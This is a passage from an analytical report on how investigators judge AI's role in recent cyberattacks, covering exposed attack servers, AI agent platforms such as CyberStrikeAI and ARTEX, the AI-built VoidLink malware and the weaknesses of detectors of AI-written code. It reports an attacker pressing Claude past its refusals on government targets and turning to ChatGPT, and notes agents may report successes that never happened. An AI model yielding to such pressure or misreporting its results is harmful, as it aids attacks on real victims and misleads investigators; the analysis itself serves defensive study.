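If q is 0.9, an investigator who began at even odds should now put the chance that the attacker took advice at about 9%. If q is 0.3, the chance is still about 41%, so the search has barely lowered the estimate. The SOCRadar servers prove that q is above zero, but its value is unknown because nobody has counted the attackers who kept their conversations elsewhere.

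Even odds are probably too low a starting point for case C. If TrendAI is right about the tools, the operator already had access to a model, and someone who has a model write a scanner will likely also ask it about a puzzling error message. If the odds start at four to one in favour of advice and q is 0.3, they fall to 2.8 to one, or about 74%, after a search finds nothing. These numbers are also invented, but they aren't outlandish. Finding no trace in six campaigns may add little to finding none in one, because an operator who always keeps the chatbot on a laptop will leave no trace in any of them.

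"Limited" is therefore best read as the minimum role AI played. Trend Micro's explanation of the word fits this reading, since it refers only to the traces that remain. The Hacker News makes a stronger claim, reporting that TrendAI found AI's role to be "confined" to developing tools and scripts, but files on a server can't establish that AI did nothing else.

Even the lower bound assumes that investigators can recognise AI-written code, though they sometimes misidentify it, and that the operator had a model write the code. An operator who downloads a scanner from a public site may have AI-written code without ever having used a model.

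The label also covers ten months, and an operator who used AI for one small script in January could have been relying on it for much more by October. If the files have trustworthy dates, TrendAI could compare the early tools with the late ones to see whether the operator began writing them faster or for more kinds of device. This would be unusually good evidence of what AI added, because it would compare the same person's work with less AI and with more.

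### When a person carries out a model's plan

In case B the researchers did find signs that a model had helped with planning, but it is hard to decide how much weight to give them. Suppose the attacker asked a model how to get inference capacity cheaply. The model suggested workflow platforms, ranked the products, set the order of work and wrote the scanners, and the attacker agreed and spent 24 days carrying out the plan. A person would have typed every command, but most of the consequential choices would have come from the model. An investigator who looked mainly at who typed the commands would call this attack human-led and greatly underestimate AI's part in it.

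If the attacker already had a method and a list of targets and had the model tidy them into a document, the plan on the server might look much the same as one the model had devised. An investigator impressed by its polish would then overestimate the model's role. The attacker might also have asked for a plan and then ignored it.

The conversation would distinguish these possibilities, because it would show who raised each idea first. Without it, an investigator can compare the plan with what the attacker did. An attacker who followed the plan item by item may have been doing little more than carrying out the model's ideas, but dropping half of it to pursue something else would show that the attacker was directing the work. The theft of land records looks like such a departure, since it didn't serve the apparent aim of getting inference capacity. That mildly favours TrendAI's view that a person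 led, although a model could also have suggested taking whatever was available.

Trend Micro's study of the Russian-speaking criminal who worked with Google's Gemini CLI suggests how much a judgment of AI's role depends on which files survive. The session logs showed that AI did nearly all of the work, and that the criminal also used it to crack passwords and plan telephone scams against elderly people in the United States and Canada. Trend Micro notes that the information needed to run the network of hijacked computers fitted into three text files totaling about five kilobytes. Without the logs, an investigator would have had only those text files and some finished software, and might well have concluded that a competent programmer had a little help with code, the same label that TrendAI gave to case C.

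### The three cases side by side

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | A short time in October 2026 | 24 days in August and September 2026 | At least six campaigns, January to October 2026 |
| Targets | At least 19 organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan | AI workflow platforms, inference services, a mapping server | Edge devices and WebLogic servers, with lists covering several countries |
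| AI's role, in TrendAI's judgement | Agents carry the whole workflow | A model speeds up a person's planning and tool-building | A model helps to make tools and scripts |
| Published evidence | An agent platform, with uniform reports on real organisations | Signs of a model in planning and tools | Signs of a model in tools, and an experienced operator's working habits |
| Main doubt | How far the agents got, and how closely a person directed them | Whose plan the person was following | Whether AI also helped in ways that left no trace |

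TECH+ reports that the three attacks have Chinese-language features in common, but this is weak evidence that they are connected. Chinese text can end up on an attack server because the operator wrote it, because it came with a downloaded tool, or because a model generated it. In case A, some of it could have come with CyberStrikeAI, whose developer is in China. Even if all three operators speak Chinese, more than a billion people do, so a shared language would not show that the attacks are linked. Shared tools cause a similar problem in investigations of state-backed hacking, where TrendAI (2026) lists them among the things that make it harder to tell who is responsible.

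A reused password, a rented server that appears in two of the cases, or a private tool found on both machines would be much better evidence of a single operator, but nobody has reported anything like that. The lack of such evidence doesn't prove that there were three operators, because the dates of case C overlap with those of both other cases and one group can keep a separate server for each job. GMOサイバーセキュリティ byイエラエ inferred that the attackers using ARTEX did this. If one group was behind all three servers, the cases would show one group using as much AI as each job seemed to need, rather than three attackers with different attitudes to AI.

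### Unlocked doors

The attackers in these cases also got in through familiar weaknesses, such as old systems and poor settings, and TrendAI based its main conclusion on this. It argues that AI has given attackers a larger workforce, but "the types of doors and the weaknesses that leave them open have not changed". The three cases don't support the claim about scale and the claim about weaknesses equally well.

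Cases B and C fit the claim about weaknesses, because a default password, a published flaw and a credential left in a configuration file are all old problems. The claim about "types of doors" is more debatable, because the attacker in case B was looking for AI workflow platforms and inference services, which few organisations had a few years ago. Sugue (2026) reports in *AWS warns internet-exposed AI systems are top target* that attempts to exploit known flaws in AI systems rose from about 680,000 to 6.2 million in a year on the fake targets that Amazon Web Services runs to study attackers.

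In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, TrendAI researchers Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues found that a significant number of AI servers are exposed on the internet with outdated software and without proper security controls. They also counted 2,130 newly disclosed AI-related vulnerabilities in 2025, about a third more than the year before. Some of the entry points are therefore new, but many systems are exposed through familiar security failures, so the advice to update software and change default passwords still applies.

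However, three cases are a very small sample. Even if they were drawn at random from all attacks on Japan and none involved a new kind of weakness, they wouldn't be enough to rule out, by the usual statistical standard, that more than half of all attacks do. If 63% of attacks involved one, three attacks picked at random would still all lack one about 5% of the time, since 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05. Other evidence makes a share that high very unlikely. The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) gives some idea of how many more attack servers there are to examine.

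The sample wasn't random either. Outsiders could study all three servers because they were exposed. An attacker who leaves a server open to strangers is probably less careful than most, and one with a valuable, unknown flaw has a strong reason to hide the files. Exposed servers will therefore tend to contain ordinary attacks on ordinary weaknesses, even if the best attackers are doing something else.

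TrendAI has other grounds for its view. It analysed 607 security incidents that Japanese organisations disclosed between January and September 2026, more than the 594 in all of 2025. Its *Deep Research* page draws a similar lesson, that organisations need to protect their internet-facing systems. The idea that AI mainly adds scale was also familiar inside the company. In it-sa 365's *AI Is Changing the Balance of Power in Cybersecurity* (2026), Udo Schneider, who leads TrendAI's work on governance and risk in Europe, argued in August that AI scales up both attackers and defenders more than it shifts the balance between them. TrendAI seems to have used the three cases more to illustrate a view it already held than to form one.

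The two attacks illustrate the claim about scale rather poorly. Case C showed the fewest signs of AI, yet its attacker kept at least six campaigns going over ten months, with target lists that reached as far as Colombia. The 44 agents in case A left reports on 19 identifiable organisations. This comparison is biased against the agents, because they worked for a much shorter time and listing a target takes far less effort than testing one. But nothing published about the three cases compares them with attacks that used scripts alone, which would be needed to measure AI's contribution.

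Better evidence comes from another exposed server, which belonged to a group that the security company Cisco Talos calls UAT-10147. In ThreatRoundup's *UAT-10147’s Exposed Server Shows AI Scales Attacks, Not Success* (2026), a summary of the company's findings, the server held 6,360 files, of which more than 200 showed strong signs that AI had helped to write them. The logs covered scans of more than 650,000 systems, mostly in the Asia-Pacific region. Among the targets, according to Joey Chen (2026), in *Countering AI with AI*, was a Vietnamese government server, where the group tried to exploit mapping software. (Joey Chen works for Cisco Talos and isn't the Joseph C Chen of the TrendAI analysis.)

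The break-ins that Cisco Talos could confirm all used old flaws that already had fixes. The group ran commands on 24 of 13,028 servers with one popular web hosting control panel, or about one in 540. This is close to the pattern TrendAI describes, in which the attackers tried many targets and got into few. The evidence again comes from an exposed server, so it has the same bias towards careless attackers. The case also suggests that AI may help attackers more by widening the range of products they can target than by increasing the number of addresses. ThreatRoundup credits AI with letting one operator probe many different technologies quickly, and writing a separate tool for each by hand would probably have taken that operator far longer.

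## Recognising AI-written attack tools from their code

Trend Micro based its label for case C on traces that AI left when the tools were made, and the count of more than 200 AI-assisted files on UAT-10147's server rests on similar signs. Analysts rarely learn whether they have read such signs correctly, because attackers seldom explain how they wrote their software. VoidLink, a malware framework (a set of malicious programs) for controlling Linux servers and hiding on them, is an exception. Several security companies looked for signs of AI in its code, and the developer's working files also came to light.

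### Signs in the code

Uniform structure is the easiest sign to explain without AI. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, compared human-written programs with the output of three models. The AI code was generally simpler and more repetitive, and more prone to unused constructs and hard-coded debugging. But these are averages, and plenty of people write repetitive code. Many programmers also use formatting tools that put all code into one style. Sysdig's *VoidLink threat analysis* (2026) found that VoidLink's debug messages had exactly the same format in every module, and that many component names included "v3".

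Dense, tutorial-style comments are a little harder to explain. Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink* describes a three-line decryption loop with a comment stating that it performs decryption. The loop belonged to a rootkit, software that hides an intrusion from the machine's owner, and people who can write rootkits don't normally need that explained. But a teacher or a beginner might well write such a comment, so it would be much weaker evidence of AI authorship in a simple scanning script.

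Leftover placeholders are perhaps slightly better evidence. Sysdig found the name "John Doe" in VoidLink's templates for decoy responses. Models often use stock names like this, but they also appear in the manuals that people copy from. Elastic Security Labs also found abandoned notes listing one "approach" after another, and a list of changes in five phases, each of which could easily have been a separate request to a chatbot. Programmers also leave notes to themselves, but these are usually less tidy.

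References to things that don't exist are even harder to explain. A model can produce a plausible name for a function or software package that nobody wrote. People misremember names too, but they normally find out when the program fails. A working tool will therefore contain few such references outside its comments and unused code.

VoidLink's start-up sequence has a related numbering flaw. In *VoidLink*, an analysis for the security company Ontinue, Downing found phases numbered up to 8, with no phase 7 and two different phase 5s. Downing attributes this to a model writing the pieces in response to separate prompts, with nobody making the numbering consistent. A person who deleted one step and pasted in another could have left the same errors.

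Saved prompts and planning files are the hardest evidence to explain without AI, but an attacker could plant them to mislead investigators, or could ask an AI for a plan and never use it. Investigators can test the second possibility by comparing the plan with the finished code, as happened with VoidLink.

### VoidLink's development files

Security researchers at Check Point first described VoidLink on 13 January 2026, and thought a coordinated team had probably spent months on it. Three days later, Sysdig put the probability of AI assistance at 70–80%. Its researchers worked from the finished program, one version of which contained some of its source code. They thought a skilled Chinese-speaking developer had most likely supplied the architecture and security expertise, and used AI for routine parts such as debug messages and templates.

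AI had done far more than that, according to Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026), published on 20 January. The developer had used TRAE SOLO, an AI assistant in a commercial programming environment. TRAE automatically saves helper files containing key parts of the user's instructions. The developer apparently copied these files to a server along with the source code and left the folder open to the internet.

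The instructions pointed the model to a text file about the intended control system and to a small existing codebase, and asked it to start with a design and a plan rather than malware code. The resulting documents divided the work among three teams, with schedules, coding standards and tests, but the teams probably never existed. Check Point Research believes one person directed the project while an AI agent wrote the code one stage at a time.

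The coding standards matched the recovered source code so closely that Check Point Research saw "little room for doubt" that the code had followed them. Its researchers also gave the planning documents to a model in TRAE, and the model began to produce code that resembled VoidLink in structure and content. This makes it very unlikely that the plan went unused.

The earliest planning document is from 27 November 2025, and a test report from 4 December records a working program of more than 88,000 lines. That is about 12,600 lines a day, for a project described in the documents as 30 weeks of work. Somebody had submitted a compiled copy to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, by about 4 December, which supports the test report's date independently of the developer's files.

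However, the developer didn't start from nothing that week. The security company Cisco Talos knows of VoidLink victims from September 2025, before the first planning document. It judges that those victims encountered version 1.0 and that the documents concern version 2.0. Cisco Talos gives the reported development time as around two months, and thinks a small team would have struggled to work even that fast without AI. So the 88,000 lines and the single week are best read as the size of version 2.0 and the time it took to reach a working state.

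Sysdig's analysis is probably the fairest test of the signs of AI in the code, because it came before anyone had published the planning files. Sysdig correctly concluded that AI had helped but badly underestimated how much. Elastic Security Labs already knew Check Point Research's conclusion when it read the source code, and a reader who expects AI-written code is much more likely to take a fussy comment as a sign of it. Elastic Security Labs also found good evidence that a person was involved, including at least four generations of the rootkit and copies compiled for particular systems, which suggest repeated testing on real machines.

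Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) calls AI's involvement "invisible" until the developer made a security mistake. That is a little too strong, given Sysdig's estimate, but the extent of AI's involvement can fairly be called invisible. A model could likewise have contributed much more to the tools in case C than their visible traces suggest.

### How automatic detectors work

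Researchers have also built software to recognise AI-written code. One type is a classifier, a model trained on code known to be written by humans or by AI until it can tell the two apart. It gives each new file a score, and the user picks a threshold above which a file counts as AI-written.

The other type measures how predictable the code is and needs no labelled samples. A language model reads the code one token (a word fragment or symbol) at a time and assigns each token a probability, given what came before. The detector treats high probabilities for most tokens as a sign that a model wrote the code. But code follows strict rules, so it is fairly predictable whoever writes it.

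Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, tested six predictability methods on code from recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Depending on the method, the chance that a random file with AI-written code got a higher score than a random human file was between 0.475 and 0.518, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Xu and colleagues' own detector corrects for ordinary predictability by comparing two versions of one small model, the first trained further on machine-written code and the second on human-written code. Each token gets the score

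s = log p(token, AI version) − log p(token, human version)

This is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio like those used for case A. If the AI version gives a token a 20% chance and the human version gives it 10%, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. If both give it 90%, the score is zero. The file's score is the average over all its tokens.

At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human-written files, this detector caught 47% of the files written at least partly by AI. When Xu and colleagues removed the comments, it caught only 21%. This matters for malware because investigators often have only the compiled program, and compiling removes comments.

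Variants of the detector wrongly flagged between 0.55% and 0.81% of 19,445 files from projects created before 2022, when few programmers had AI help. The false alarm rate for individual lines was about 17%, so highlighting the "AI lines" in an attacker's script would be misleading.

### When the code is unfamiliar

Two other studies tested detectors on code unlike their training data. For *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) assembled about two million samples in nine programming languages, with AI code from 77 models. In *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Chauhan and Nur (2026) describe a classifier they trained for a research competition. Its 500,000 training samples were all solutions to algorithm problems, and 91% were in Python.

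The table gives macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms and gives human and AI code equal weight. Scores can be compared within a row but not between studies. Orel and colleagues' figures are averages over many detectors, while Xu and colleagues' figures are for the token-score detector at the 1% threshold.

| What changed | Study | Familiar code | Changed code |
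|---|---|---|---|
| Programming language | Orel and colleagues | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Purpose of the code | Orel and colleagues | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Both, for much of the test | Chauhan and Nur | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| The models that wrote it | Xu and colleagues | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| AI finishes a file that a person began | Xu and colleagues | 0.89 | 0.50 |

In Orel and colleagues' tests, the detectors' scores fell most when the code had an unfamiliar purpose. On such code they scored below 0.46, the score for random guessing on the full test set. They tended to mistake human code for AI code rather than the reverse. Every detector classified certain human samples as AI, but they never all classified the same AI sample as human.

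Chauhan and Nur's classifier performed much better, but it still flagged about 24% of human samples as AI, including a two-line function without comments. It also classified a heavily commented GPT-4 function as human, apparently because the function resembled a tutorial. Elastic Security Labs, however, took tutorial-style comments in VoidLink as a sign of AI. Both readings can be reasonable, since such comments are common in tutorials but not in rootkits.

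Xu and colleagues' detector handled code from new models without difficulty, although the score of a conventional classifier built on the same small model fell from 0.79 to 0.72. Mixed files were much harder to classify. The detector scored 0.50 on files that AI had finished, which is poor given that calling every file human would have scored 0.39. AI-written code that a person has edited is also mixed and would probably cause similar problems, though Xu and colleagues didn't test that directly. Orel and colleagues' best detector classed 58% of their hybrid samples as entirely AI-written and recognised only 39% as hybrid.

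None of the three studies tested its detectors specifically on attack tools, whose purpose would differ from that of the code most detectors were trained on. The main part of VoidLink is written in Zig, which is not one of the nine languages Orel and colleagues covered. Suppose a server held 6,360 files, as many as UAT-10147's, and people had written all of them. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% would wrongly flag about 64 files, and one with a rate of 24% would flag about 1,500. A count of flagged files therefore means little unless somebody has measured the detector's error rate on similar code.

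Code is also unlikely to show which models the attackers in Japan used. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) reports up to 95.4% accuracy at identifying which of a set of candidate models wrote a C program. But in Orel and colleagues' broader test, where detectors only had to identify the model family, the best detector reached a macro F1 of 0.33. The average across all detectors was 0.15 for models included in training and 0.05 for new ones.

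### Writing a tool and running an attack

Even if investigators were certain that AI wrote a tool, they could infer little from that about who ran the attack. Cisco Talos traced attacks with VoidLink to a group it calls UAT-9921, which seems to have been active since 2019. The group broke into servers using credentials it already had or known types of flaw in Java software, then scanned the surrounding networks for more targets. AI wrote almost all of VoidLink, but the group "does not seem to be using AI-enabled tools" once an intrusion is under way.

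Under TrendAI's scheme, these attacks would probably belong with case C, in the category "limited AI assistance". That category can therefore include an attack whose main tool is 88,000 lines of AI-written code, which the group might never have had without AI.

Conversely, if an agent in CyberStrikeAI runs one of the platform's older scanners, the scanner's code will show no sign of AI, even if the agent chose the target and acted on the results.

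A tool's developer and the attacker using it may also be different people. Cisco Talos found that UAT-9921's operators had source code for some of VoidLink's modules, which suggests a close connection to the developer, but it couldn't tell how separate the operators and the developer were. It couldn't rule out authorised security testing either.

As AI comes to write most ordinary software, signs of AI in code will become less useful for telling attackers apart. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of attackers who let agents run their attacks have AI-written tools, compared with 20% of those who work by hand. Finding such a tool then has a likelihood ratio of 4.75 in favour of an agent. If the 20% rises to 90%, the ratio falls to about 1.06, and the finding is almost no evidence either way. TrendAI found signs of AI in the tools of both case B and case C, so those signs already don't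 distinguish the two cases.

Check Point Research now advises analysts to assume that AI helped to develop any malware they examine, even when they see no sign of it. It also notes that VoidLink's developer used the same method that legitimate programmers adopted during 2025, writing detailed specifications for an agent to build from. Folders of AI-written plans will soon be ordinary on attackers' servers too.

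Specific oddities should stay useful for longer. A second program with no phase 7 and two phase 5s would very likely have come from the same project as VoidLink, even if AI-written code had become common.

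## Other attack servers: ARTEX, earlier campaigns and the count of 1,000

Signs of AI in a tool's code don't show who ran the attack, so an investigator also needs records of the attack itself. Several security teams have found such records on servers that other attackers left exposed. Some servers held whole conversations between an attacker and a model, while others held little more than an installed program. Comparing these finds gives a sense of how good TrendAI's evidence about CyberStrikeAI was.

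### ARTEX in South Korea

On 7 October 2026 the American security company CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to thefts of data from South Korean banks and other financial firms. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) came out about two weeks before TrendAI's analysis, and both relied on evidence from attackers' own machines. Like CyberStrikeAI, ARTEX is an open-source program from China.

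Coker (2026) reports in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* that researchers traced all the attacks to one internet address, where they found a copy of ARTEX and an open folder. The folder contained a Chinese-language document with instructions for a model on how to carry out penetration tests. The document mentioned a second address, in Hong Kong, which CrowdStrike judged to be the attacker's main server. Open folders there held ARTEX's settings, session histories from Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent), and files in which Claude keeps notes from one session to the next.

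With only the first server, CrowdStrike would have known that the attacker had an AI tool and a page of instructions for a model, but would have known little about how the attacker used them. The session histories on the second server contain the attacker's own requests. According to Coker, the attacker used ARTEX mainly to find weaknesses and break into particular services, and asked Claude for help in finding Korean groups on the messaging app Telegram that trade in stolen data. That request suggests that a person made the important decision to sell the data.

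CrowdStrike also identified the models, which TrendAI could not do for any of its three cases. ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash. The attacker used GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and Grok 4.6 for some of the Claude Code sessions. Claude Code can evidently work with models other than Claude, so finding the program on a server doesn't establish which model the attacker used.

The evidence of break-ins is also better than in case A, where the published evidence covers only the testing of targets. Shinhan Bank reported a breach affecting 25,000 people, and Yegaram Savings Bank reported one affecting 40,000. The attacker reportedly got into one bank through a service that lets brokers check loan progress, and into another through a system for employees working on their phones. But CrowdStrike had not confirmed how many organisations were affected, and Coker's account doesn't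 separate what ARTEX did at each bank from what the attacker did by hand. CrowdStrike describes the AI tools as working "alongside traditional offensive capabilities".

CrowdStrike also concluded that AI tools can let a criminal carry out several intrusions in a short time. This is plausible for a campaign that lasted from late September to early October, though ordinary scripts might have been enough. The headline of Moon (2026), *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, expresses CrowdStrike's view in terms very close to TrendAI's remark about unlocked doors.

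In one of the sessions, the user also entered personal details, including a location in the Chinese province of Guangdong, which CrowdStrike thinks probably belong to the attacker. Stanciuc (2026), in *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools and a China suspect*, reports that the person may be a 26-year-old but that CrowdStrike cannot confirm the link. This caution seems right, because people also give chatbots details about friends, customers and invented characters.

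### Japan: the logs first, then the server

Analysts in Japan were debating whether the attackers used AI before they had examined a server. On 8 October, ITmedia NEWS's *止まらない不正アクセス、背景にAIの“超高速攻撃”か* (2026) quoted an expert who thought it unnatural to assume that the attackers weren't using AI, but who said that nobody could determine this from outside for a single incident. The next day, Cyber Security Cloud's *国内で相次ぐ不正アクセス、AIエージェントによる攻撃の可能性* (2026) described traffic that resembled the work of an AI agent.

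GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae similarly concluded, in a post of 14 October, that AI had probably carried out attacks on Japanese companies. Its researchers based this on forensic logs, the records that investigators collect after a break-in. They then examined the infrastructure that the attacks had come from, and announced on 19 October that they had found ARTEX there.

The order matters because GMO had interpreted the logs before it found ARTEX. If the server had held only scripts and scanners, that interpretation would have looked wrong. An analyst who found ARTEX first wouldn't face the same test, because almost any burst of quick, varied requests would then look like an agent at work. Elastic Security Labs had this problem with VoidLink's source code.

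This test was imperfect. CrowdStrike had published its findings about ARTEX a week before GMO's first post, so GMO's researchers may have been expecting AI whatever the logs contained. A company can also decide not to write a second post if its guess turns out to be wrong, so readers are more likely to hear about the successes. One success is also weak evidence, because a way of reading logs that is right only half the time will pass a single test half the time. It will pass five in a row only about 3% of the time.

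With both the logs and the server, GMO could connect a real break-in to a machine with an autonomous AI tool on it. It couldn't rule out a fast, well-written script from the logs alone, and the server alone wouldn't have shown that the attacker had used it against a particular victim. The evidence still doesn't link the tool to individual steps in the attack. To establish that link, an investigator would have to match the times of requests in a victim's logs with ARTEX's own record of what its agents decided, and GMO's post contains no such comparison.

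### Twenty targets, six more servers and eight leaks

The ARTEX server targeted about 20 Japanese companies, nine of them in the same industry, and almost no companies in other countries. GMO used this pattern to look for similar infrastructure and found six more servers that used AI and mainly targeted Japanese companies.

| Server | Main industries targeted |
|---|---|
| 1 | Digital gifts, retail distribution |
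| 2 | Education, gifts, printing |
| 3 | Points and gifts, marketing |
| 4 | Insurance, finance |
| 5 | E-commerce, media, logistics |
| 6 | E-commerce |

Three of the six lines mention gifts or points. A thief can spend or resell these without finding a buyer for personal data, and the traffic that Cyber Security Cloud studied included attempts to find a way to take other customers' points. Whoever wrote the list seems to have thought about money. This suggests that a person chose the industries, though a model could have proposed them to someone who asked which websites were worth stealing from.

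The six servers are weaker evidence of a general pattern than they seem. GMO found them by looking for machines like the first, so it isn't surprising that they also used AI and concentrated on Japan. The post names ARTEX only on the first server and doesn't identify the AI tools on the other six. It also leaves out how many attack servers GMO examined without finding any AI, which readers would need to know to judge the headline's claim that AI was the source of many of the intrusions.

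Eight of the companies that GMO identified as targets had announced leaks in September or October, and GMO concludes that a single group caused several of them. EconoTimes' *GMO Says ARTEX Was Used in Attacks on Japanese Companies* (2026) is more careful, noting that GMO did not tie each leak to a particular system and that CrowdStrike's report did not establish that the same operator carried out the attacks in Japan and South Korea. Different groups can use the same open-source tool, so its use in several attacks is only weak evidence that one group was responsible.

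Whether eight leaks are too many for a coincidence depends on how many targets the seven servers had in total and what share of similar companies suffered a leak anyway, neither of which has been published. If the servers had 100 targets between them and 2% of similar companies leaked data in those two months, chance alone would produce about two leaks among the targets, and eight or more only about once in a thousand times. If the share was 10%, chance alone would produce about ten. The share for all Japanese companies must be far below 2%, but these were online shops and gift services in a season when attackers were hunting for such sites. Eight is probably more than coincidence would produce, which supports a connection between the servers and at least some of the leaks but doesn't establish that one group ran all seven servers.

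GMO says its account of the targets covers only the infrastructure it could observe, and that it was still investigating whether the attackers had also targeted countries other than Japan and South Korea. It gave its findings to law enforcement, which may eventually be able to determine who rented the servers.

### Two campaigns in Latin America

TrendAI had worked with much fuller records before it examined the three Japanese cases. Trend Micro's *バイブハッキング* ("Vibe Hacking"), a May 2026 study by Joseph C Chen, covers two campaigns in Latin America that the company calls SHADOW-AETHER-040 and SHADOW-AETHER-064.

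The attacker behind SHADOW-AETHER-040 left a control server open, where TrendAI found the attacker's command-line conversations with an AI agent. The agent sent the attacker's requests to Claude and ran the commands Claude returned. The conversations indicate that the attacker broke into six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026 and stole data from some of them.

The study's introduction describes AI agents carrying out every stage, from first access to theft, but in the detailed account the attacker did some of the work. The attacker first found weak servers with a vulnerability scanner and set up a foothold on them, then told the agent to move further into the network. The attacker watched the agent work and interrupted to correct it when it went off course. Trend Micro concludes that the attacker treated the agent as an assistant and did not leave everything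 to it.

This campaign would fit two of the labels that TrendAI used five months later. AI took part in the whole workflow, as in an AI-driven attack, but a person led it, as in an AI-assisted attack. Both facts are known only because the conversations survived. The operator in case A could have supervised the agents just as closely.

The Mexican case is also relevant to the 19 uniform reports. The attacker had the agent keep a folder of notes on each victim, recording what it had collected and how it had attacked, so that it could resume unfinished work later. A person corrected the agent as it worked, but an outsider who found only the folders might have thought a self-directing platform had produced them.

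The conversations show that the model often refused to help once the attacker revealed that a target was a government body, and that the attacker kept trying until it complied. A finished tool or report would not show this. The attacker's persistence is strong evidence that they wanted the attack to continue, whatever share of the commands the agent ran.

Even a full conversation doesn't prove what happened to the victim. *高度なサイバー攻撃キャンペーンにおけるAI悪用によるスケール化のインパクトと対策* (Sasaki, 2026), a paper for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, discusses what appears to be the same campaign, which Bloomberg reported in February. The press reported the loss of tax and residents' records for more than 195 million people. Mexico has roughly 130 million inhabitants, so the figure presumably includes duplicates or people who have died or moved abroad. Two of the supposed victims, the national electoral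 institute and the state of Jalisco, denied that they had been harmed, and by May the government had published no details.

Victims have reasons to deny a breach, but an agent can also mistake a test system for a real one or report a success that never happened, and an investigator who relies on its notes will repeat the mistake. Trend Micro does not name its six government bodies, so outsiders can't tell whether the denials concern any of them. Sasaki also cites a finding by the company Gambit Security that the attacker turned to ChatGPT when Claude refused. If so, the Claude conversations cover only part of the attacker's help from AI.

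Trend Micro reports no such conversations for SHADOW-AETHER-064, which targeted Brazilian financial institutions from April 2026. The company inferred the use of an agent from the attackers' scripts, which contained passages that read like a model reasoning with itself and making its own decisions. It thinks an agent wrote the scripts to handle small tasks as they came up, but it could not identify the model.

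Passages like these are better evidence than tutorial-style comments because they may refer to what happened a moment earlier. If a script includes a comment that the last attempt failed and that it will therefore try something else, the comment is hard to explain unless a model was following the results. But a person could have pasted the error messages into a chatbot and copied the new script back. In that case, the model would have chosen the steps but not acted alone.

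The two campaigns shared so many tools and methods that TrendAI at first suspected a connection. It treated them as separate mainly because one attacker seems to speak Spanish and the other Portuguese, and it acknowledges that their real relationship is unknown. The study also records some intrusions that ended because the agents found no way further into a network. Victims rarely announce failed attacks, so attack servers are one of the few places where an investigator can learn how often agents fail.

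### FortiGate: a program and some traffic

The evidence that attackers used CyberStrikeAI earlier against Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls is much weaker. Team Cymru's traffic records show that one address running CyberStrikeAI also contacted the firewalls, but they don't show which program made the contact. An attacker could have run an ordinary scanner from the same machine. The Hacker News now says attackers used CyberStrikeAI in that campaign, which may well be true, but these records don't confirm it.

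The table compares case A with the four investigations in which researchers had at least some of the attackers' files.

| Case | Most direct published evidence of AI's part | Model | Evidence of break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEX, South Korea | Session histories and settings | DeepSeek v4.1-flash and others | Banks reported breaches |
| ARTEX, Japan | The tool on an attacking server | Not named | Eight targets announced leaks |
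| SHADOW-AETHER-040 | Conversations with the model | Claude | Recorded in the conversations, but two reported victims deny harm |
| SHADOW-AETHER-064 | Reasoning left in scripts | Not identified | TrendAI reports compromised servers |
| CyberStrikeAI, case A | An agent platform and uniform reports on 19 organisations | Not identified | None published |

Case A has the most emphatic label of the five cases but is one of the less well documented in TrendAI's published material. Joseph C Chen worked on both the Mexican and the Japanese servers and would have known the value of any conversations, so it is a little surprising that the published accounts of case A don't mention any.

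### The count of 1,000 servers

A much larger count comes from an investigation led by JPCERT/CC, Japan's coordination centre for computer security incidents, with help from overseas security firms. By November, it had found about 1,000 servers online since October that were suspected bases for AI-driven attacks, according to a Kyodo News story in The Straits Times. JPCERT/CC is tracking 600 to 700 of them.

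The only details the story gives about the method are that the centre identified AI tools on the servers and that most hosted platforms such as ARTEX. The investigators probably searched the internet for the pages or banners that such tools show to visitors, as Team Cymru did for CyberStrikeAI. Reading the files on 1,000 machines would be much harder, because most attackers presumably don't leave their folders open. Some did, and their servers held tools for taking apart smartphone apps. Attackers can use these tools to learn how an app exchanges data with a company's systems, then attempt unauthorised access by the same route.

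One server contained traces of an Anthropic programming tool. The story reasonably treats this as a sign that the attackers were using AI to improve their hacking. But as in the South Korean case, the tool could have been running another company's model.

Many of the servers seemed to be searching for weaknesses and trying to steal configuration files, not just hosting a program. If most of the 1,000 were doing this, the count is decent evidence of widespread attacks with AI tools. However, the story doesn't give a number for the servers caught doing this, and its wording is cautious throughout ("suspected", "may have", "appeared"). The full headline includes "likely used", but the shorter version shown when readers share the article online omits "likely".

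The count of servers also doesn't show how many attackers there are. The South Korean attacker had at least two machines, and GMO thinks the people it was following set up a new one for each campaign. Other servers may belong to security staff, or to people who installed ARTEX out of curiosity after it appeared in the news in early October, when JPCERT/CC began its investigation. But a search of this kind would miss attackers who hide the tool behind a password or run it on a machine with no public address.

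Nor does hosting a tool show how far it acted alone. Its owner may have tried it once and given up, may use it only as a convenient scanner, or may be approving each step. Suppose, with invented percentages, that attackers own 70% of the 1,000 servers, that half of those are in active use, and that on 40% of the active ones the agents work for long periods without instructions. Then

1,000 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 140 servers

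With 90%, 80% and 80%, the answer is 576. Nothing in the Kyodo story favours one of these numbers over the other.

The total is even less useful for estimating what share of all attacks AI carries out. That would require a count of attack servers without AI tools, made in the same period and with equal effort. The 1,000 would be half of all attack servers if there were 2,000, but only 2% if there were 50,000. Investigators can find ARTEX by searching for its banner, but attackers who use ordinary scripts have no comparable banner to search for.

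### Careless attackers, missing logs and planted files

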